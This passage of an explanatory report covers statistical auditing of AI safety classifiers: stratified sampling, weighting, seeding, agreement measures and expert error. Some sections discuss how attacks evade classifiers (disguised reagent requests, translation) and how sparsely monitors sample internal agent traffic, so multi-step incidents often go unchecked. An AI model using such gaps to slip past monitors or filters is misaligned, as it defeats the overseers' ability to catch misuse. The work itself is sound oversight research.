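Recall also depends on the misses in the passed traffic. Suppose a classifier correctly flagged 1,500 violating exchanges last month. Its recall was 94% if it missed 100 others, but 9% if it missed 15,000. The flagged exchanges would look the same in both cases.

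If the auditor adds a random sample of passed exchanges, the panel will probably find no violations in it, because violations are so rare in passed traffic. If about 10 million exchanges passed and 1,090 of them were violations, the rate would be roughly one in 9,200. A random sample of 1,000 would contain no violations about nine times out of ten. To find ten, the panel would have to read about 92,000 exchanges.

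### Strata and weights

A better approach is to divide the traffic into parts, called *strata*, sample each at its own rate, and correct for the different rates afterwards. A two-stage cascade like the one that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 already divides traffic into three strata: exchanges the system flagged, exchanges the probe escalated but the system then cleared, and exchanges the probe never escalated. The cleared exchanges are a good place to look for misses because there are relatively few of them and they all scored high on the probe.

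Within each stratum, the auditor picks exchanges at random. The *sampling weight* of a chosen exchange is the number of exchanges in the traffic that it stands for. If stratum $h$ contains $N_h$ exchanges and the panel reads $n_h$ of them, the weight is

$$w_h = \frac{N_h}{n_h}$$

If the panel reads 500 of 5,000 flags, for example, each one stands for 10. To estimate the total number of violations in the traffic, the auditor multiplies the number found in each stratum, $v_h$, by the weight and adds up the results:

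$$\hat{V} = \sum_h w_h v_h$$

This is a special case of an estimate that the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. In their version, every sampled item has its own chance of selection $\pi_i$, and its weight is one divided by that chance:

$$\hat{V} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $S$ is the sample, and $y_i$ is 1 if exchange $i$ violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Over repeated samples, the estimate averages out to the true total. A poor choice of strata makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. Estimated recall is the weighted number of violations among flagged exchanges divided by $\hat{V}$.

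Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, used the same design to study security rules that programmers write for the coding agent Claude Code. A program extracted 4,661 candidate rules from 481 public files. A language model sorted them into three groups: candidates unrelated to security, security rules that one of Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce, and security rules that none could. Two security practitioners then read 60 candidates from each group without seeing the model's answers. The unrelated group had 3,791 candidates, so each one they read from it represented about 63. A third of the sample came from rules the model had matched to a control, but after weighting, Yan estimated that only 4.4% of the extracted security rules had a match under the strictest standard.

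The weighted estimate works only if every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Rules that Yan's program failed to extract had no chance of selection. To find out how many it had missed, a practitioner read 50 complete files and recorded 95 eligible rules, of which the program had captured 66.3%. This worked because the files contained about two rules each. Reading the same amount of ordinary chatbot traffic would probably turn up no violations.

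A hazard audit can miss exchanges if the auditor draws the sample from the classifier's records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking of biological-weapons content and the logging of flags on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. An auditor who sampled from the classifier's logs could not have selected these exchanges, and weighting the sample could not have corrected for that. Sampling from the model's transcripts is safer because they exist whether or not the classifier ran.

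### A worked audit

The numbers in this audit are invented, except for the flag rate of 0.05% and the escalation rate of about 5.5%, which Cunningham and colleagues measured. The model handles 10 million exchanges, and the panel reads 2,500 of them.

| Stratum | Exchanges | Read by the panel | Weight | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 500 | 10 | 150 | 1,500 |
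| Escalated and cleared | 545,000 | 1,000 | 545 | 2 | 1,090 |
| Never escalated | 9,450,000 | 1,000 | 9,450 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 10,000,000 | 2,500 | | 152 | 2,590 |

The panel read one in 10 of the exchanges the classifier flagged and one in 545 of those it cleared. It found 150 violations among the 500 flagged exchanges it read and two among the cleared ones. Weighting each violation by the number of exchanges it represents gives an estimated 1,500 violations caught and 1,090 missed, so recall is 1,500 out of 2,590, or about 58%. Without the weights, recall would appear to be 150 out of 152, or 98.7%. Precision is 150 out of 500, or 30%, and needs no weights because all the flagged exchanges come from one stratum.

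The 58% is also much less certain than the precision. Finding two violations in 1,000 cleared exchanges is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere between 0.02% and 0.72%. That is between about 130 and 3,930 missed violations, which puts recall between 28% and 92%, even if there are no misses at all among the exchanges that the probe never escalated. The margin on precision is only about four percentage points either way. (These ranges assume that the auditor draws single exchanges. If the auditor draws whole conversations, violations will come in clumps and the ranges will be wider. Yan faced the same problem with rules from the same file and calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole files.)

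The panel in this example spent too much of its time on flags. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that, to estimate a total as precisely as possible, the number of items read in each stratum should be proportional to

$$N_h \sqrt{p_h (1 - p_h)}$$

where $p_h$ is the share of violations in the stratum. For the flags, this comes to about 2,300, and for the cleared exchanges about 24,300. Of the 1,500 exchanges that the panel read in these two strata, only about 130 should have been flags. An auditor who wants to know the precision for each clause of the policy will need more than that, but it would be a mistake to read flags just because they are interesting.

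Large weights also magnify the panel's errors. If the experts had wrongly judged one harmless exchange in the bottom stratum to be a violation, that error would have added 9,450 to the estimated misses and cut recall from 58% to 12%. The auditor should therefore send every violation found in passed traffic to adjudication before applying the weights. Adjudication won't help if the violation is real, because a correct finding would move the estimate just as far. The auditor would then have to say that the sample was too small to give a useful figure.

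### When the panel finds nothing

The zero in the bottom row of the table does not mean that the probe missed nothing. If a share $p$ of the exchanges in a stratum are violations, the chance of finding none in a random sample of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. The auditor can ask how large $p$ could be before a clean sample became surprising, meaning that it would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for small $p$ gives

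$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 1,000 clean reviews, the violation rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. In a stratum of 9,450,000 exchanges, that allows for up to 28,350 misses. If there were that many, recall would be 1,500 out of 30,940, or about 5%.

Recall is probably well above this figure. For recall to be this low, the bottom stratum would need a violation rate of 0.3%, higher than the 0.2% the panel found among the cleared exchanges, which the probe had scored as more suspicious. If the probe ranks exchanges well, the rate should be lower at the bottom. But the audit is meant partly to test the probe, so an auditor who relies on this assumption should state it next to the result.

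Without that assumption, the only way to bring the limit down is to read more. To show that the bottom stratum contains no more than 500 violations, the panel would need

$$n = \frac{3 \times 9{,}450{,}000}{500} = 56{,}700$$

clean reviews. If two experts each spend three minutes on every exchange, this takes 5,670 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Recall could still be as low as 49%, even if the estimate for the cleared exchanges were exactly right.

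### Verification bias

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. Patients who screen positive for a disease usually get a biopsy or another definitive test, while most who screen negative get no further testing. If researchers calculate the screening test's accuracy only from patients with a definitive diagnosis, they leave out most of the people whose disease it missed, and the test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) looks too high. In 1983 the biostatistician Colin Begg and the physician Robert Greenes published a correction for this error, now known as *verification bias*.

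The bias also makes the false-positive rate look too high, because the definitive test is given mostly to people who tested positive. In the worked audit, the panel read 2,348 permitted exchanges, of which the classifier had flagged 350, an apparent false-positive rate of 15%. Applying the sampling weights gives 3,500 out of about 10 million, or 0.035%. The classifier misses two violations in five and rarely blocks a permitted request, but an auditor who ignored the weights would conclude that it catches nearly every violation and often blocks ordinary users.

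In their basic form, Begg and Greenes's correction and the weighted estimate give the same result. Both take the disease rate among verified patients with a negative result and apply it to everyone with a negative result. This is valid only if the choice of whom to verify depends on the test result and other recorded facts, and on nothing else connected with the disease. Doctors often break this condition by ordering a biopsy for a patient who tested negative but looks ill. An auditor who lets reviewers open whichever passed exchanges look suspicious also breaks it. Drawing exchanges at random within each stratum satisfies the condition.

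Anthropic's review of the contractor traffic has the same weakness. According to The Next Web, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the eleven months, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. The article mentions no sample of the transcripts Sonnet 5 left unmarked. The review is therefore good evidence about the marked transcripts, but its conclusion about the other traffic depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed.

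### Looking where misses are likely

If violations cluster just below the classifier's threshold, the auditor can find more of them by sampling the exchanges in that range as a separate stratum. Suppose that, in the worked audit, the auditor separates the 20,000 cleared exchanges with the highest scores from the other 525,000, and the panel reads 500 from each group. The panel finds 20 violations in the high-scoring sample, which scales to an estimated 800 misses in that group, and none in the other sample.

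With the same amount of reading, the auditor now has a better lower limit on the number of misses. At 95% confidence, the high-scoring group alone contains at least 490, compared with about 130 for all the cleared exchanges in the original audit. The upper limit has hardly improved, because finding no violations in 500 of the other 525,000 exchanges is still consistent with up to 3,150 violations among them.

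This method assumes that an exchange's score is related to how likely it is to be a violation. That is probably true for borderline questions, but it may not be for successful attacks, since the attacker is trying to get a low score. For example, the answers that disguised reagents as food flavourings could have scored no higher than recipes on a classifier that saw only the output. The auditor can sample heavily near the threshold but should keep sampling lower down as well. As long as some exchanges from every stratum are read and weighted correctly, a wrong guess about where violations cluster makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

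A second detector can find misses that score low on the first. The auditor runs it over the passed traffic and treats the exchanges it flags as a separate stratum. In a cascade, the auditor can run the second-stage classifier on a random share of the exchanges that the first-stage probe did not pass on to it, which takes little compute. This would show how often the probe fails to pass on an exchange that the better classifier would have refused.

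The second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues compared how three of their classifiers, all trained on the same kind of data, ranked attempted attacks. The probe and a separate fine-tuned classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did. A second detector with a different design is therefore probably better than one with the same design in a different size. A language model from another developer that reads the policy directly may be better still, since it is less likely to share a misreading of the constitution.

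Two detectors can be used to estimate how many violations both of them missed, if we assume that the second detector catches the same share of the classifier's misses as of its catches. Suppose experts confirm that the classifier caught 1,500 violations and that the second detector caught 900 of those, or 60%. The second detector also caught 300 that the classifier missed. If those 300 are 60% of the classifier's misses, the classifier missed 500 in all, 200 of which the second detector missed too, and the classifier's recall is 75%. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

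But well-disguised violations are likely to be hard for both detectors to catch. If the second detector catches only 20% of the violations the classifier missed, then the classifier missed 1,500 and its recall is 50%. The calculation will usually overstate the classifier's recall, and the two detectors' results don't show by how much.

### Seeding known violations

In *seeding*, the auditor sends the classifier exchanges that experts have already judged to violate the policy and counts how many it flags. If it flags 240 out of 300, its recall on the seeds is 80%, with a 95% range of about 75% to 84%. Finding 300 violations by randomly sampling the passed traffic in the worked audit would require reading nearly three million exchanges.

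The result applies to real traffic only if the seeds resemble real violations. Suppose 200 of the seeds are plain requests, of which the classifier catches 190, and 100 are disguised, of which it catches 50. Its recall on the seeds is 80%, but if four in five real violations are disguised, its recall on real traffic is 59%. The auditor can correct for this difference, but needs a sample of real violations to estimate what share are disguised, so seeding can't entirely replace sampling.

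Red-teaming is a convenient source of seeds, and Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes and classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from it. They sensibly excluded red-teamers whose work had gone into classifier training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against their best probe. This is encouraging, but paid red-teamers pursuing set questions may behave quite differently from ordinary users who happen to violate the policy. Seeds from red-teaming can also make the audit circular. For an earlier cascade, the researchers set the first-stage threshold to catch the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. If an auditor took seeds from the same examples, a high score would only confirm that the researchers had set the threshold as intended.

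Seeding would also have helped interpret the review of contractor traffic. Red-teamers on those platforms had tried to get harmful content, so their transcripts were already a kind of seed. Sonnet 5 marked 378 of them. If Anthropic knows how many of the unmarked transcripts contained harmful biology, it could calculate how much the model missed.

Seeds can also show whether the classifier is running at all. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that it regularly sends identical test prompts to its models on its own service and on Amazon's and Google's clouds to check that the same content is blocked everywhere. By then, the contractor platforms had been without blocking for about nine months. A few test prompts there would probably have exposed the problem, but the report did not treat those platforms as a source of risk.

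The auditor should put some seeds in the experts' reading queue too. Airports do this with baggage screeners, projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags, because people who almost never see a target tend to overlook it. An expert who has read 900 harmless questions about cell biology may skim the next one. If the panel catches only 80% of the seeds, the rule of three becomes $3/(0.8n)$, and the number of clean reviews needed rises from 56,700 to about 70,900.

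### Model labels corrected by experts

A language model can label far more exchanges than a panel can read, but its labels contain errors. *Prediction-powered inference*, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, uses expert verdicts on a random subset to correct the model's total. For a stratum of $N$ exchanges, of which experts read $n$, the estimated number of violations is

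$$\hat{V} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{N}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - f_j)$$

where $f$ is the model's label and $y$ is the experts' verdict, each 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The first term counts the exchanges that the model labelled as violations. The second estimates how far that count is off.

Suppose a model labels all 545,000 cleared exchanges and marks 1,500 as violations. Experts read a random 1,000 of the 545,000 and disagree with the model on one, which the model marked as a violation and they consider permitted. Each exchange in the sample represents 545 cleared exchanges, so the corrected estimate is 1,500 − 545 = 955 violations.

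An inaccurate model makes the method's estimate noisier but does not bias it, provided that the experts' subset is a random sample of the same traffic, the experts are right, and nobody has adjusted the model to fit their verdicts on those exchanges. The method is therefore safer than using the model's labels alone.

Using the model's marks may not help much when violations are rare, though. If 900 of its 1,500 marks are correct and it misses another 190 violations, the model is wrong about 790 exchanges in a stratum with 1,090 violations. With 1,000 expert reviews, using the marks then reduces the typical sampling error from about 770 violations to about 660, an improvement of only 15%. A second disagreement of the same kind would have moved the estimate from 955 to 410.

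The auditor can do better by treating the exchanges the model marked as a separate stratum. If the panel reads 300 of the 1,500 marked exchanges and finds 180 violations, the estimate for this group is 900, give or take about 80. The unmarked exchanges remain difficult to estimate. If the panel read 1,000 of the 543,500 and found no violations, the result would still be consistent with up to about 1,630 violations in that group. A model that misses less leaves fewer violations there, but the auditor can't confirm this without reading a great many exchanges or running a seeding test with realistic examples.

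### Complaints and appeals

Users also report wrong verdicts to the developer. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* asks programmers to contact support if they think the classifiers have wrongly blocked a request, and says this feedback helps reduce false positives. It also warns that some harmless material can trigger the filters, including the long strings of letters and digits that identify versions of a program. An auditor might not think to look for this kind of error, and a random sample of a few hundred flags could easily miss it.

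But the developer can't use complaints to estimate how often the classifier is wrong, because nobody knows each user's chance of complaining. Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks 3,500 exchanges, 500 from professional laboratories and 3,000 from everyone else. The laboratories complain about one block in 10, and the others about one in 200. The developer receives 50 complaints from laboratories and 15 from other people. From these complaints, it might conclude that laboratories suffer 77% of the wrong blocks, when their true share is 14%.

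The developer's own advice can make complaints even less representative. On the same help page, the developer suggests that programmers have their software automatically resend blocked requests to the older Claude Sonnet 4. Users of such software may never notice that a classifier blocked a request, so complaints could fall while the number of wrong blocks stays the same.

Complaints about missed violations are even rarer, because someone who wanted a forbidden answer has no reason to report getting it. Anthropic lets users report harmful or dangerous answers from within its products. These reports probably come mostly from people who didn't want the answer or were testing the model, so auditors are unlikely to learn much from them about people who did want it.

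Complaints can reveal unusual errors, and the auditor can put them in a separate stratum to use them without distorting the estimate. The panel reads every exchange in that stratum, so each has a weight of 1. The auditor still samples the remaining flags at random and weights them accordingly.

### What developers have published about sampling

No developer appears to have published the rates at which it samples customers' flagged and passed exchanges for expert review. Without those rates, an outsider can't turn a count of errors into an estimate of precision or recall.

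Offline monitoring, or checking traffic after the fact, is one possible source of such samples. In May 2025 Anthropic described it as a potential way to find attacks in use and to measure how often people discovered new ones. In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring for chemical and biological weapons because it had not found the results "actionable enough to prioritize". It said it consults experts and runs internal evaluations to check whether its classifiers cover the right areas, but it gave no sample sizes. Offline monitoring would still be useful for an audit because it could pick out passed exchanges for the panel to read, even if it is a poor way to catch attackers quickly and never leads to a ban.

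The most detailed sampling rates appear in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. They cover Anthropic's internal use of its models, where the purpose is to catch AI agents that misbehave. Language models check 100%, 25%, 5%, 0.2% or about 0.02% of the traffic, depending on its type. A further stage filters out false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining records a week. Those 50 are not a random sample because they come from what the filter leaves, so on their own they are weak evidence of what the monitors miss.

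Sampling works differently for catching incidents than for estimating their frequency. According to the post, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. If the monitor picks each action independently, an incident of 10 actions has only a 2% chance of having any of them checked, and an incident needs about 350 actions to have an even chance. A random sample at this rate could still give a good estimate of how common such actions are if there are enough of them, since each one checked would represent 500. Anthropic has probably raised some of its sampling rates since then. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, reports that the company had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

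OpenAI tests its models, including GPT-5.6, on difficult cases from real traffic. It built these tests around conversations in which earlier models had responded poorly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Sampling weights could correct for this selection if OpenAI published how it chose the cases. But the tests run without the surrounding safeguards, so even weighted results would measure the model's behaviour, not the classifier's.

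## Measuring agreement between classifier and experts

After weighting, the worked audit gives an estimate for each of the four cells:

| | Experts: violates | Experts: permitted |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| **Passed** | 1,090 | 9,993,910 |

There are several ways to calculate agreement from such a table. For this classifier, the results range from 0.30 to 0.9995, depending on how the ten million exchanges in the bottom right cell are treated.

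### Raw agreement, precision and recall

*Raw agreement* is the share of all exchanges on which the classifier and the experts reach the same verdict, here 9,995,410 out of 10 million, or 99.95%. Almost all this agreement comes from recipes, homework and other exchanges that nobody would have flagged. If the developer switched the classifier off and let everything through, the only disagreements with the experts would be on the 2,590 violations, and raw agreement would rise to 99.97%.

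Precision (30%) and recall (58%) leave out the correct passes. Precision is the figure for someone deciding how far to trust a flag, and recall the one for someone worried about what gets through. The F1 score combines them. If $a$ is the number of correct flags, $b$ the number of wrong flags and $c$ the number of misses, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c} = \frac{3{,}000}{7{,}590} \approx 0.395$$

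The F1 formula weights a wrong flag and a miss equally, which few people would accept for weapons. Suppose a more cautious version of the classifier flags only 1,341 exchanges in the same traffic, 777 of them correctly. It wrongly blocks 564 exchanges, compared with 3,500 for the original, but misses 1,813 violations, compared with 1,090. Both versions have an F1 score of 0.395.

### Kappa and its paradoxes

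Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, asks how much better two raters agree than they would by chance. With $p_a$ for raw agreement and $p_e$ for chance agreement,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of exchanges that each rater marks as violations. The classifier marks 0.05% and the experts mark 0.0259%. Two raters who marked exchanges at random at these rates would agree 99.924% of the time, because both would pass nearly everything. That leaves 0.076 percentage points of possible agreement beyond chance. The classifier and the experts achieve 0.030 of those points, so kappa is about 0.395.

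It is no accident that this matches the F1 score. If $d$ is the number of correct passes, kappa can also be written as

$$\kappa = \frac{2(ad - bc)}{(a+b)(b+d) + (a+c)(c+d)}$$

When $d$ is very large, the terms without it hardly matter, and dropping them and cancelling $d$ leaves $2a/(2a+b+c)$, the F1 score. *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval* (Hripcsak and Rothschild, 2005) drew attention to this limit because many studies of search have no well-defined number of negative cases. Hazard audits have a mild form of the same problem. An auditor who counts single messages instead of whole conversations may add millions of correct passes, which raises raw agreement but does not change F1 and barely changes kappa. For scoring a classifier on real traffic, kappa adds practically nothing to F1, and it also does not show whether the errors are wrong flags or misses.

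In 1990 the epidemiologist Alvan Feinstein and the statistician Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa. One is that kappa can be low when raw agreement is high. If the classifier and the experts agree on 900 of 1,000 exchanges, and the 100 disagreements are split evenly between wrong flags and misses, kappa depends on how many of the agreements are violations. It is 0.80 when the agreements consist of 450 violations and 450 permitted exchanges, but 0.23 when they consist of 20 violations and 880 permitted exchanges.

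The other paradox is that kappa can rise when the errors become lopsided. If the 20 agreed violations and 880 agreed non-violations stay the same but all 100 disagreements are wrong flags by the classifier, it marks six times as many violations as the experts do. Kappa still rises from 0.23 to 0.26, because two raters who flag at such different rates would agree less often by chance.

The low kappa in the first paradox seems right for a hazard audit, since agreeing on 880 harmless exchanges is not hard. But comparing kappas can mislead an auditor, because kappa also depends on how common violations are. If violations became ten times as common in the worked audit, while recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, kappa would rise from 0.395 to about 0.68. A higher kappa for cyber than for biology may only mean that violations are more common in cyber.

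Verbal labels make this worse. Landis and Koch's widely used scale labels a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", but they admitted that the cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

### Alpha and AC1

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that occurred, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

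$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of readers, tolerates missing votes, and can treat some disagreements as larger than others. These advantages disappear when two raters choose between two verdicts. According to the documentation of GATE, a toolkit for annotating text, alpha on unordered categories differs only slightly from Scott's pi, a version of kappa that averages how often the raters give each verdict before calculating chance agreement. Kappa, pi and alpha all come to 0.395 in the worked audit. Alpha is more useful for checking whether readers within the panel apply the policy in the same way, because different readers see different exchanges.

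The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 to avoid the paradoxes. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For two verdicts, with $\pi$ as the average share that the raters mark as violations, this is

$$p_e = 2\pi(1 - \pi)$$

*High Agreement and High Prevalence*, an article on the kappa paradox, points out that this figure cannot exceed 0.5. When violations are rare it is close to zero, so there is almost no chance agreement to subtract, and AC1 is nearly the same as raw agreement. That makes it a poor measure for a hazard classifier, as a comparison with a switched-off one shows:

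| Measure | Working classifier | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 99.95% | 99.97% |
| Precision | 30% | undefined |
| Recall | 58% | 0% |
| F1 | 0.395 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.395 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.395 | about 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.9995 | 0.9997 |

AC1 is useful as a check on kappa when two experts label a sample with a high proportion of violations. But its values aren't comparable with kappa's, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying Landis and Koch's labels to it. Both an AC1 of 0.9995 and the switched-off classifier's AC1 would count as "almost perfect" on their scale.

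### Headline figures from three studies

Three studies from 2026 show how a summary figure can hide poor results on the cases that matter. None compares a deployed hazard classifier with an expert panel, so they are evidence more about measures than about classifiers.

In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) gave 18 short test prompts to three small language models and labelled the 54 answers. One of the models also judged all 54, including its own 18. On safety risk, the judge agreed with 72.2% of Reynolds's labels, but a judge that always answered "no risk" would have agreed with 79.6%. Reynolds marked 11 answers as risky, and the judge matched none of those labels, so all 39 agreements were on the other 43 answers. Kappa was 0.14, low enough to suggest a problem. Reynolds was the only human labeller and had also written the prompts. The judge could see a description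 of the expected behaviour, which should have made its task easier.

High values can be just as unreliable. The same judge agreed with Reynolds on 98.1% of the labels for refusals, with a kappa of 0.79, but only two of the 54 answers were refusals. When Reynolds repeated the experiment with other judges, the one that agreed best on whether the models had completed their tasks scored 77.8%, against 66.7% for always giving the most common label. That judge never used the label "partial success", which applied to 11 answers. A model reader in a hazard audit could similarly score well by never voting "unclear".

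*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested a small classifier that first selects the relevant policy from a tree of policies and then judges whether the material is safe. It was right on 91.78% of 79,987 labelled cases from four domains. In the content moderation domain, it wrongly marked 54.31% of the safe examples as unsafe. Accuracy in that domain was still 85.20% because only about a quarter of the examples were safe (calculated from the published error rates). Ordinary traffic is almost entirely safe, so a classifier with the same error rates would block more than half of it, and its accuracy would drop to about 46%.

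The third study measured precision, which is usually a good guard against this problem. Yan had a language model answer two questions about instructions for a coding agent, and compared its answers with a reference that two security practitioners had agreed on. The model's precision was 0.894 on whether an instruction was a security rule and 0.350 on whether one of the agent's built-in controls could enforce the rule. Someone who saw only the first figure would have badly misjudged the model's answers on enforcement, which was the subject of the study.

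The model found every match that the practitioners accepted, but its precision was low because its instructions told it to count uncertain cases as matches, and because it often accepted controls that could block a command but couldn't check the rule's condition. For example, no permission setting can detect whether a programmer is publishing software "only when cutting a release". The study's main result, the estimated share of rules with a matching control, also depended on how strictly one reads "match". It was 16.6% based on the model's judgments, 14.3% under one practitioner's loose reading, and 4.4% under the strict reading.

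Yan's practitioners agreed on 111 of the 115 rules that both considered security-related, with a kappa of 0.89 and an AC1 of 0.95. This strong agreement makes the reference more credible, but it does not measure the performance of the model, whose precision on the same question was only 0.350. Yan acknowledges that the agreement also does not prove that the guide the practitioners followed draws the boundary in the right place.

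### When the experts are wrong

So far the experts' verdicts have counted as correct. But if experts wrongly labeled even 0.1% of harmless exchanges as violations, a very low error rate for people doing repetitive reading all day, the effect on measured recall could be large. If they read all 9,450,000 exchanges that the probe never escalated, they would record about 9,450 false misses, more than six times the number of violations the classifier caught. The panel reads only 1,000 of these exchanges, but it still has a 63% chance of making at least one such error, which would be enough to ruin the estimate of recall.

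Epidemiologists correct for errors of this kind with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. If the experts recognise a share $s$ of true violations and wrongly condemn a share $f$ of permitted exchanges, the rate they report, $p_{\text{obs}}$, is a mixture of the two:

$$p_{\text{obs}} = s\,p + f(1 - p)$$

Solving for the true rate $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - f}{s - f}$$

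The correction barely changes the precision estimate for the flags. With $s$ at 90% and $f$ at 2%, a reported precision of 30% becomes 32%. The estimate of misses in the passed traffic is much more sensitive to $f$. The panel found violations in 0.2% of the exchanges that the probe escalated and the system cleared, which gives about 1,090 misses before correction. The corrected number is about 909 if $f$ is 0.05%, about 606 if $f$ is 0.1%, and zero if $f$ is 0.2%. In the bottom stratum, where the panel found no violations, an $f$ of 0.1% gives an estimate of about −10,500 violations.

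Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, say that the method often produces negative estimates, a known weakness, and criticise it for treating the error rates as certain. An auditor can replace a negative estimate with zero, but doing so routinely makes the average estimate too high. A negative estimate may also mean that the assumed error rate is wrong for this traffic.

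Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, set out the conditions under which the correction works. The experts should be more likely to condemn a violation than a permitted exchange, and the two probabilities must at least differ, since $s = f$ makes the denominator zero. The experts' error rates must also be the same in the audit as in the test that measured them. Finally, the interval must account for the uncertainty in those rates, for example by resampling both the audit and the test many times and measuring how much the result varies.

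Their example shows how large that uncertainty can be. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test in East Africa, 5.3% tested positive. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The correction used a false-positive rate from a validation study with only 32 HIV-negative women, one of whom had tested positive. Estimating an expert error rate of 0.1% to within half its value would require about 16,000 exchanges already known to be harmless, several times as many exchanges as in the whole worked audit.

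Reviewers' error rates also vary with the difficulty of the material. In *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of fault detection in industrial machinery, reviewers wrongly reported a fault in 57.9% of a set of especially hard recordings. The study assumed false-positive rates of 5% to 10% for pools of easy recordings and 15% to 30% for a pool with many hard ones, and corrected each pool separately. Experts in a hazard audit probably make more mistakes on exchanges about virology than on those about holidays. Using an error rate from their training exercises, which deliberately include ambiguous cases, would overcorrect the bottom stratum.

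It is usually better to have a second expert reread every apparent miss. The worked audit had only two, so this takes minutes. If the second expert independently made the same kind of error 0.1% of the time, the expected number of false misses in the bottom stratum would drop from 9,450 to about 9. Two experts with the same training won't be fully independent, but even if the second repeated a fifth of the first one's mistakes, the number would be about 1,890. The auditor should mix in some exchanges that the first expert permitted, so that the second doesn't know what the first decided.

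Rereading only the apparent misses pushes estimated recall upward, because it can remove violations from the count but can't add those the first reader overlooked. An auditor who rereads all the apparent misses also needs to reread a random sample of the permitted exchanges and weight the results accordingly. The seeds in the reading queue give a separate estimate of how often the panel overlooks violations.

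### Weighting errors by severity

Policies such as Anthropic's cyber rules grade violations by severity, and missing a request for ransomware is worse than missing a request for a routine penetration test. Suppose 90 of the 2,590 violations in the worked audit are prohibited uses and 2,500 are high-risk dual use. The classifier catches 30 of the 90 and 1,470 of the 2,500. Overall recall is still 58%, but recall for prohibited uses, the most dangerous requests, is 33%.

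An auditor can give each grade $k$ a weight $g_k$ and calculate a severity-weighted recall:

$$R_g = \frac{\sum_k g_k \times \text{caught}_k}{\sum_k g_k \times \text{violations}_k}$$

Weighted recall is 48% if a prohibited request counts 20 times as much as a dual-use one, and 39% if it counts 100 times as much. The traffic can't show which weight is right, because that depends on how bad the drafters think each outcome would be. The drafters should therefore set the weights before they see the results, and the auditor should also publish the recall for each grade so that readers can apply other weights. Wrong flags need grades too, because the developer chose to accept blocks inside its safety margin, while a block on debugging is usually just a mistake.

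Grades also affect how to measure agreement within the panel. If one expert says "prohibited" and another says "high-risk dual use", both would have the classifier block the request, but ordinary kappa counts this disagreement the same as one between "prohibited" and "benign". Cohen's *weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses, and alpha can do the same. Someone again has to choose how much credit to give, so the auditor should report that choice with the result.

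### Domains, languages and groups of users

Combined accuracy can hide opposite kinds of error in different hazard domains. Hu and colleagues' classifier had a combined accuracy of 91.78%. In content moderation, it wrongly flagged 54.31% of safe material and let through only 1.76% of unsafe material. In cybersecurity, it wrongly flagged 3.19% of safe material and let through 21.17% of unsafe material. A developer would need to make it less strict in content moderation and stricter in cybersecurity.

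The same can happen with languages. Suppose the classifier catches 1,450 of 2,100 violations in English and 50 of 490 in all other languages. Recall is then 69% in English and 10% elsewhere, and anyone who noticed could evade the classifier by translating their questions. An overall rate of one wrong flag in 2,900 permitted exchanges can also hide large differences between users. If professional biologists send 2% of permitted exchanges and receive half of the 3,500 wrong flags, the classifier blocks about one in 114 of their permitted exchanges, compared with one in 5,600 for everyone else.

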